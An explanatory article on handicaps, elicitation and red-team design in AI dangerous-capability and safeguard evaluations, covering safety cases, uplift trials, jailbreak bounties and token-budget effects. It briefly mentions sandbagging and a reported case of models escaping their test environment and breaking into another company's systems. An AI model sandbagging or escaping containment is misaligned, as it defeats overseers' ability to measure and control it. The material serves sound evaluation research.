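# Handicaps in AI Safety Evaluations When Red Teams and Models Are Mismatched

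## What is a handicap in an AI safety test, and why is one needed?

A handicap in an AI safety test is a deliberate change to the test's conditions that helps or hinders one side. It is meant to correct for a known mismatch, usually between the people who attack a model in the test and the people who may attack it later. For example, a company that can pay for three weeks of attacks, but worries about criminals who will keep trying for years, might show its testers how the model's filters work so that they get further in the time they have. This may make the result a better guide to what those criminals could eventually do, although it does not make the test more realistic, since real criminals will not see the filters.

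### The tests and the decisions that depend on them

Handicaps matter most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a well-defended network or making a biological weapon. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno asks how much closer a model moves a particular actor towards a particular harm. The answer depends on the actor. A model that explains uranium enrichment is little use to an ordinary person without centrifuges, but it may help a state that already has them. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists three main ways to test for misuse: automated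 assessments, expert red-teaming, and uplift trials with human volunteers.

A red team is a group of people or AI systems that plays the attacker. In some tests it stands in for a criminal who uses the model as a tool, and in others it tries to get past the model's defences. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt its attack to the system it is testing. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

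Companies tie test results to decisions through if-then commitments, which require them to apply certain protections if a model crosses a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every new frontier model goes through automated tests with score levels that OpenAI sets in advance. An internal committee reads the results and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

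In 2026, OpenAI gave a model the Critical rating for the first time, for Astra's cybersecurity abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It then judged them sufficient for release, but planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework.

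If a test misses an ability, the model may be released without the safeguards it needs. Exaggerating an ability makes users wait longer for a useful model and leads safety staff to spend their effort in the wrong place. Missed abilities are harder to catch. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a successful attack proves the ability exists, while a failed one does not establish the limit of what the model could do. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026. Zhang notes that even after extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

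### What goes into a test result

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a practice server. They set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a word or part of one, and the number of tokens serves as a measure of the computation the model uses. They put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which it can type a command, see the result and try something else. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further after the developer has finished it, using rewards or chosen examples such as solved hacking exercises.

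The public version of the model might well refuse the task because of the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, use filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and check users' accounts. To test what a model can do without these safeguards, evaluators ask for a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

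Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, whether by prompting, tools, more computation or further training. Under-elicitation means that the model performs worse than it could with more or better elicitation. Even specialists expect some under-elicitation. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the best performance a well-motivated attacker could. A model can also widen the gap between its result and its ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

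Evaluators also use the word "affordance" for anything a side may use or know during a test. Tools, queries, time and information are all affordances, and most handicaps change them.

### Four mismatches

Tests differ from the situations they stand for in at least four ways that call for a correction:

1. Testers have fewer resources than real attackers. A few contractors with a month to spare may stand in for an intelligence service with years.
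2. Testers are less able than the model. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their isolated environment, and had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
3. Testers use today's methods, and attackers will use next year's. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one benchmark and 71% with a better scaffold, Barnett and Thiergart report.
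4. Outside evaluators get less access than the developer has. Two of them had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Poor access is the easiest of these to repair, at least in principle, because the developer can grant more of it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where evaluators send queries and read the answers, from white-box access, where they can also inspect the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. They expect that deeper access and more time would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. But the developer decides how much access to give, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes, and outsiders often get only black-box access.

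Money and time can narrow a gap in resources between evaluators and attackers, but evaluators need to know how large the gap is. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, whose full abilities are classified. When the model is more able than its testers, spending more may not be enough. Evaluators can fine-tune a model to bring out a skill humans can demonstrate, but they have no training examples of attacks that no human has thought of. No one can test with methods that do not exist yet, either. In its framework, OpenAI responds by treating any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world and reassessing as techniques improve.

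### Helping one side or hindering the other

A handicap can strengthen the red team by giving it more queries, more time, better tools, permission to fine-tune the model being tested, or information that real attackers would lack. If the attacker in the test is a model, evaluators can also give it oracle feedback, which means telling it during the test whether an answer it submitted is correct.

A handicap can also restrict the model or weaken its defences. Evaluators can use a helpful-only version, switch off filters and monitoring, or cut the model's tools and token budget until weaker testers can keep up with it. Some handicaps can be classed either as weakening the defence or as helping the red team. Removing a filter, for example, does both, because the red team no longer has to evade it.

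*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses both. Its imagined attacker is a lone novice with less than $30,000. The red team is more skilled and tries to get the model to fulfil a list of harmful requests. Red teamers may take the requests in any order and choose the easy ones, whereas a real attacker needs answers in the order the project requires. They also learn the score of every answer they submit. Instead of banning their accounts, the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A separate team works out how long a ban would actually delay an attacker. Leaving out the bans is a handicap that gives the developer more attacks to learn from, and the time adjustment keeps the missing bans from being counted as a weakness.

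Not every affordance in such a test is a handicap. Clymer and colleagues also give the red team the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, but only to match what novices will have. A short deadline imposed by the release schedule is one of the mismatches that a handicap might correct. It is not a handicap itself, because nobody chose it to correct anything.

Evaluators also need to know how large the mismatch is, and often they don't. Zhang mainly criticises developers for leaving their assumptions about attackers implicit or vague, and proposes writing down six things about the attacker before the test begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Without a profile like this, evaluators can't tell how far a red team falls short of the attacker, and can only guess how much extra help to give it.

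A handicap also requires that attackers not have the same advantage as the testers. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if the developer publishes them. Attackers can then fine-tune the model just as the testers did, so the test no longer has a built-in safety margin.

A safety test is meant to produce a trustworthy estimate of risk, so it may have to be as lopsided as the real attack. Handicaps in sport are instead meant to give both sides a fair chance of winning. For example, golf handicaps take strokes off the weaker player's score, and racing officials make the better horse carry more weight.

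### Twenty hours against two thousand

A hypothetical case shows what goes wrong without a correction. A developer wants to know whether its safeguards have a hole, and thinks the chance is 50%. If there is a hole, skilled people would take 500 hours on average to find it. The attackers the developer fears will spend a total of 2,000 hours looking, but its red team has only 20 hours and finds no hole.

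If discoveries come at random and at a steady rate, a team that works for *t* hours will miss an existing hole with probability e^(−*t*/500), which is 96% for 20 hours. The red team was almost certain to fail whether or not the hole was there, so its failure should lower the developer's estimate of the chance of a hole only from 50% to 49%. If the hole exists, the attackers have a 98% chance of finding it.

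| Hours of skilled attack | Chance of finding the hole, if it exists | Belief in a hole after the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 49% |
| 200 | 33% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 2% |

Kaur (2026) gives the general rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test procedure draws harm from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). Here that ratio is 0.96/1, so a failed attempt lowers the odds by only 4%.

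Now suppose the developer cannot pay for 2,000 hours, and instead gives the team a full description of the filters and a score after every attempt. If this help makes each of the team's hours worth a hundred of an attacker's, the team's 20 hours equal 2,000 attacker hours, and failing to find a hole is strong evidence that none exists. If it makes each hour worth only ten, the middle row of the table applies and the chance of a hole is still 40%. The red team reports the same failure in both cases, so the developer cannot interpret it without knowing how much the help was worth.

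Giving the red team more and more help does not solve the problem. Kaur considers a procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against both dangerous and acceptable models. A failure is then equally likely with either kind of model (a ratio of exactly 1), so it provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. A red team that could read the developer's source code and turn off the filters might get through every time, but the developer would learn very little about what outsiders could do.

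### Other names for the practice

Few people in the field say "handicap". Those who test capabilities mostly speak of "elicitation", and AISI, the British institute, has a checklist for it in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They call the shortfall an "elicitation gap" or "evals gap", terms that *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces through earlier work by testing organisations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether their elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers would attempt. It gave one company 75% and criticised it for not giving more detail on the resources it assumes attackers have.

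People who test safeguards use the terms "affordances" and "conservative assumptions". Clymer and colleagues ask for a red team with "equal or greater affordances" than the novices it represents, and they call an assumption conservative when it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "bounding" and proposes comparing the labour and skills of evaluators and human attackers to judge whether the evaluators' efforts bound the attackers'.

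A handicap is closely related to a safety margin, or "safety buffer", which is the gap evaluators keep between a measured result and the level they judge dangerous, to cover what the test missed. Evaluators apply a margin when they interpret the score, whereas a handicap changes the test itself. A developer who uses both has to take care not to correct for the same weakness twice.

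## When can a red team stand in for real human attackers?

Developers can't ask terrorists to take part in a test, so they reason from the red team to the real attackers:

1. The red team is at least as capable as the attackers it replaces.
2. It had at least as much access to the model, and knew at least as much about it.
3. It tried.
4. It failed.
5. So the real attackers would fail too.

Even if the first four statements are true, the fifth is only probable, because a red team can be unlucky and miss something that an equally skilled team might find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. The argument is stronger when the red team is much more capable than the attackers and works for much longer, because a short run of bad luck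 then makes little difference.

### Comparing labour and skill

In an essay for Redwood Research, Josh Clymer, who co-wrote the example safety case mentioned earlier, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. First, the developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden weaknesses that get into the company's code each month. It then builds a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. Next, it gets the best performance it can on the proxy task. Finally, it uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the real risk.

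In the elicitation step, the red team replaces the users whom the developer doesn't trust. Clymer calls it a "bounding adversary" if it is at least as dangerous as those users, even if it doesn't resemble them. If a well-paid security consultant can't get a dangerous result out of the model, a terrorist probably can't either. Developers who worry that the model might misbehave on its own also need a bounding adversary for the model, which is much harder to find.

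Clymer thinks whether a red team can stand in for human attackers depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. At 2,000 hours a year each, the contractors would put in 200,000 hours. About 34 terrorists would have to spend every waking hour of the year on the model to match that.

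A red team needs enough people as well as enough skill to stand in for real attackers. For example, each red teamer might have a 1 in 100 chance of finding a particular hole in the safeguards in a year, and each ordinary user a 1 in 500 chance. Twenty red teamers would then have an 18% chance of finding it between them, while a thousand ordinary users would have an 86% chance. Most of those users may be harmless hobbyists, but if one of them posts the discovery online, a terrorist can use it. The developer therefore has to compare its red team with everyone whose discoveries an attacker could pick up, which is a far larger group than the attackers.

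Clymer's contractors are not more capable than the whole open-source community, whose members keep publishing better ways to train models and better scaffolds to run them in. Clymer argues that they don't have to be on any given day, because they can read the same publications as the terrorist. But a test covers only the methods known at the time, and Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble a bounding adversary for the entire field of machine-learning research as it develops. Clymer therefore proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the test as methods change. Repeating the test helps only if the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can add protections or withdraw it.

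A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI played the attacker itself before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's High level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models. OpenAI based its decision to release the model partly on these results.

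This is good evidence about attackers who have the methods of 2025 and no more skill than OpenAI's staff, but weaker evidence about later attackers, who will have better methods and a model that OpenAI can't recall. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers in this position to consider the whole range of modified versions others might produce, instead of judging a single system.

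### Advantages that attackers lack

Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to be better than attackers, not just equal to them. A developer that relies on a failed red-team attack is assuming that its evaluators found every route to harm that an attacker might use. It can be confident of that only if the evaluators are better at searching than attackers are. Part of this advantage may come from skill, and the rest could come from affordances that attackers don't have, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task.

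In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could in principle use a red team to stand in for real attackers, but they doubted that anyone was doing so. They considered it "extremely likely" that evaluations at the time overlooked important threats or under-elicited the models. They also doubted that evaluators could keep their advantages to themselves, since experts believed a determined state could steal the weights of the leading models.

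How much these doubts matter depends on the attacker. A professional red team with a helpful-only model has a considerable advantage over a novice, and theft of the weights probably wouldn't eliminate it. But the team's skill doesn't help with a threat that nobody thought to test, and a novice might stumble on such a threat as easily as a professional.

Evaluators may have no lead over state attackers. One reason to worry less about states, according to Barnett and Thiergart, is that skilled people may find it easier to do the work themselves than to get it from a model no better than they are. They add that this changes once models exceed human abilities or make attacks cheap enough to run at scale. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in 2026 suggests that, in cybersecurity at least, developers can no longer assume states will have little use for their models.

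*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that insiders can bypass the identity checks and monitoring that restrict other people. A red team that attacks through an ordinary customer account doesn't have an employee's access, however skilled it is, so its failure doesn't show that an insider would fail.

### Effort and luck

Clymer and colleagues note that red teamers may not try very hard because they work for the developer, own shares in it, or get bored. Their hypothetical developer therefore hires contractors with no financial stake in the company, pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It also runs a public bounty programme that pays people only when they get the model to answer a harmful request.

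Not everyone who signs up for a bounty programme is attacking the model. In its human tests, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted a participant's queries as red-teaming only if the filters had refused more than 5% of them. Other participants may have joined for another reason, such as free use of the model. Participants also self-reported how long each attack took to develop, so the hours in such tests are estimates.

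Two earlier tests of the same kind of filter had opposite outcomes after similar amounts of work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on every request in a list. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found one. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood attacks for five days, but on the last two days four people got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

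Luck could account for the first result. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, an effort of 3,000 hours has a 44% chance of finding none. A developer that had seen only the first test might have concluded that people with similar resources would fail. The two tests also differed, since the first had ten requests and the second, the demonstration, had eight. Anthropic acknowledges that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told people at once whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week although it could have repaired them.

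Participants spent an average of about 16 hours each on the problem in the first test and 11 in the second, so few of them can have tried the kinds of attacks that a determined person might develop over months.

Experts who keep trying usually succeed. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A developer can therefore seldom argue that attackers would fail because a strong red team did. But in tests for biological misuse, AISI also found that one model took 40 times as much expert time to break as another released six months earlier. A figure like this doesn't show that attackers would fail, but a developer may be able to use it to argue that most of them would give up before succeeding.

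### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues base their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, on this second argument. Their case concerns an assistant that would be dangerous without its safeguards. AISI, which took part in the work, explains the purpose in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*: if developers could say how much protection corresponds to an acceptable risk, they could base release decisions on red-team results.

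The attacker is the lone novice described earlier, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts on the threat write a list of harmful requests that such a person would need to make, and keep it from the staff who build the safeguards. The red team then tries to get the requests answered, with several advantages:

| What the red team gets | What a real novice faces |
|---|---|
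| Free choice of which requests to attempt, in any order | Needs particular answers in the order the project requires |
| Repeated submissions without penalty, up to one every five minutes | Loses time whenever a wrong answer causes a setback |
| A correctness score for every submission | Has to try an answer out to learn whether it works |
| Access and information equal to a novice's or better | Has whatever is public or for sale |

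Each advantage should make the safeguards look easier to evade than they would be for a novice, and so raise the estimated risk. Clymer and colleagues could have been stricter or more generous with the red team. Penalising every wrong submission would be more realistic, but it works only if the red teamers don't already know the answers, and people who take the same test month after month will learn them. The most generous option is to give them the correct answers in advance and ask them to get the same information out of the model.

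One adjustment to the test favours the defence. The developer plans to repair known holes every 24 hours, but during the test it repairs the safeguards after every three successful requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. Without the extra repairs, a red teamer who found a hole could rush through the whole list of requests before the next repair, whereas experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore regard the adjustment as conservative. If the experts are wrong, the extra repairs make the safeguards look better than they are.

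The test produces a curve for each red teamer, relating hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests answered. The developer adds the time that would have been lost to account bans, combines the curves, and extends the trend to requests the team did not reach. This extrapolation can be unreliable because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can get all the remaining requests answered with almost no further effort, so a curve that has risen slowly for weeks may suddenly steepen. Partly for this reason, the red team keeps working after release, with permission to search the internet for new methods and a budget to buy them.

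The developer next has to work out how many attackers the extra hours would put off. Let *p*₁(*t*) be the chance of success for a novice who spends time *t* on the project with an unprotected assistant. Let *Q* be the number of requests the novice makes per day, and *E*(*r*) the number of days needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. Without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the novice needs *E*(*r*) more days to reach the same point, so the new chance of success, *p*₂, satisfies

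*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

The expected harm per year is then

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates this once for a world with the protected assistant and once for a world without any assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

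As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts a year. A novice using an assistant without safeguards needs 60 answers and gets three a day, which takes 20 days. The chance of success is zero before then and 10% afterward. The red team's results imply that evading the safeguards for 60 requests would add 100 days. Without any assistant, the novice would need 200 days to have the same 10% chance.

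| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Protected assistant | 120 | 5% | 0.05 |
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.02 |

The protected assistant adds 0.03 successes a year, or about one every 33 years. If novices take longer than the red team to evade safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues intend them to, the true figure is lower. If someone publishes a method that works for every request, the 100 extra days fall to almost zero and the risk returns to the figure in the top row.

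Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of this kind. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to complete their projects. The simulated developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it would act in time. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and it would be far too long for a harm that someone could cause within days. They also assume that the new method doesn't lead more people to try, although news of a working jailbreak might well encourage them.

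The main calculation depends on six further assumptions. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. A fixed number of attempts is spread evenly over each year. Each attempt is independent of the others. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time a project takes. Novices send a protected assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one. They also make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more.

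Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false, but think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They base this on expert judgement and have not tested it. Independence looks especially doubtful, since attackers can learn from one another. The assumption that only time matters looks just as doubtful, because a helpful assistant could also give more people the confidence to begin. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. Still, it lets critics see which number to dispute, unlike a bare report that the red team found nothing.

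### What people can do without the model

The "no assistant" row is the one red-team exercises most often leave out. A red team may show that a model gives dangerous instructions, but the model adds little risk if people could have found equally good instructions with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely compare the result with what motivated people could do using ordinary tools.

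Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing three groups on the same task: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If people can do the task only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a separate warning sign. They list nine earlier evaluations, mostly by AI companies, with reported ratios between 0.94 and 2.5. The data is public for only one of the nine.

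A comparison group can greatly change the interpretation of a result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading AI models with their safety filters off. In the group with AI, 69% kept human cells alive and growing through several rounds, compared with 55% of the internet-only group. For the three core tasks together, the success rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without.

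So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Their 95% interval for the uplift ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes a doubling but excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. Vaccaro and colleagues would also require a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

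Novice red teamers may understate what novice attackers could do with practice. In Hong's trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a novice who learned to rely more on the model could outperform the study's participants without knowing any more biology. Vaccaro's model-only group is useful because it shows when the person is holding the model back.

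The two trials don't contradict each other, because one measured laboratory work and the other measured answers to problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift across such different tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, including about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial's finding of little or no uplift may not hold for them.

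Different ways of calculating uplift can also rank attackers differently. Vaccaro and colleagues divide one success rate by the other, whereas Clymer and colleagues subtract one risk from the other. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, the ratio is 5 and the gain is 0.4 percentage points. If it raises a state laboratory's chance from 50% to 60%, the ratio is 1.2 and the gain is 10 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of attacker, since the danger from a state may rise less in relative terms but more in absolute terms.

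## How much do more computation and more attempts raise a score?

When the attacker in a test is a model, evaluators can increase the attack effort without hiring anyone. They can raise the model's token budget, let it try again after a failure, or give it oracle feedback on whether to keep trying.

In the AISI-led study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured all three effects. They ran three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused AISI's results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. The first hacking benchmark is a set of 71 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find text hidden in a computer system. The second, The Last Ones, is a 32-step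 attack on a simulated company network.

The models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag exercises and up to 100 million on the network attack. If the working text of a run on the main benchmarks passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it kept submitting essentially the same one.

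On the main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received oracle feedback, and the run ended at the first correct answer. The hacking benchmarks had five runs per task, all with oracle feedback.

### What a larger token budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at these enlarged budgets with scores at the budgets other evaluators usually allow. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that the gains can be compared.

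| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
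| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench score rose by 1.3 points when the budget rose by only 37%, which is a larger gain per tenfold increase than on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues also started from the most generous TerminalBench time limit in ordinary use, 3.3 hours, although the median limit is 15 minutes. An evaluator who uses a typical limit may therefore miss much more than 1.3 points. On HealthBench, the score barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold.

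These are averages over six models, and the individual models differed a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues give margins of ±10.4 points for Humanity's Last Exam and ±11.0 for FrontierMath, nearly as large as the gains. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so one or two can noticeably change the result.

Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its work as it goes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 account of this research, gives running code and testing an exploit as examples. A model that writes a faulty exploit can run it, read the error message and fix the fault, using more tokens each round. It gets no such feedback when it gives poor medical advice. This explanation fits the table reasonably well, although it fits SWE-Bench Pro less well, since models can run code there too.

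### Scores that are still rising when the test ends

A score at a fixed budget doesn't show whether the model had finished improving. McFadyen and colleagues therefore measure how fast the score is still growing at the cap, the largest budget they allow:

growth at the cap = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where *y* is the score at a given budget. The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, converts it to points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 50% with 5 million tokens and 53% with 10 million, growth at the cap is 3/0.30, or 10 points per tenfold increase.

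If a model's score is still rising quickly at the token cap, it is a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens. All six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag exercises and three of five on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have got stuck early, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack.

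McFadyen and colleagues treat growth below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau. This threshold is equivalent to a gain of 0.3 points from the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two late successes are enough to exceed it. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success adds 1.7 points. A curve that is barely above the threshold may therefore count as rising only because of luck.

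A flat curve can also understate what a model can do. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it ran out of tokens. More tokens would not have changed those runs, but a prompt or scaffold that got the model to try something different might have.

Low token caps distort the results of newer models most. In the July account, AISI measures models by their 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that kept its cap at 2.5 million would have underestimated both how capable its models were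 and how quickly they were improving.

Newer models gain more from large budgets mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. They don't always use fewer tokens. Hard tasks also tend to be long, and a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. With a budget of less than 30 million tokens, no model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

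### Choosing the budget

A large token budget is a handicap only if it exceeds what the attackers would use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has up to $30,000, could pay for about 3,000 average runs. For such an attacker, a limit of 2 million tokens is unrealistically low, and even 50 million is not especially cautious.

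Budgets beyond that get expensive for evaluators, who have to run many tasks several times each. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

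The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens for models from every period it examined. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation at the time of use to perform equally well, so giving a weak model much more computation is an inefficient way to imitate a stronger one.

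One way to choose a budget is to find where attacks are cheapest. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March study, proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high for very small budgets, because almost every attempt fails, and rises again for very large ones, because the extra tokens go to runs that are already hopeless. Here is an invented example:

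| Tokens per run | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 50 million | $10 | 20% | $50 |
| 200 million | $40 | 25% | $160 |

An attacker who can retry as often as needed would choose the middle row. If a failed attempt would alert the victim, the attacker has only one chance and may prefer to pay $40 for the extra 5 points. An evaluator who tests only at the lowest budget would underestimate that attacker.

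McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets instead of just one, and comparing old and new models at the same budgets. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that companies' preparedness frameworks should also account for realistic uses with very large budgets. To make such tests practical, AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops testing where an estimate is already precise or stable and continues where it is still uncertain.

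### Telling the model when it is right

Most developers' benchmark results count only one answer per run. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score on all five main benchmarks. The next table shows how much scores rose from the first submission to the end of the run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) |
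|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

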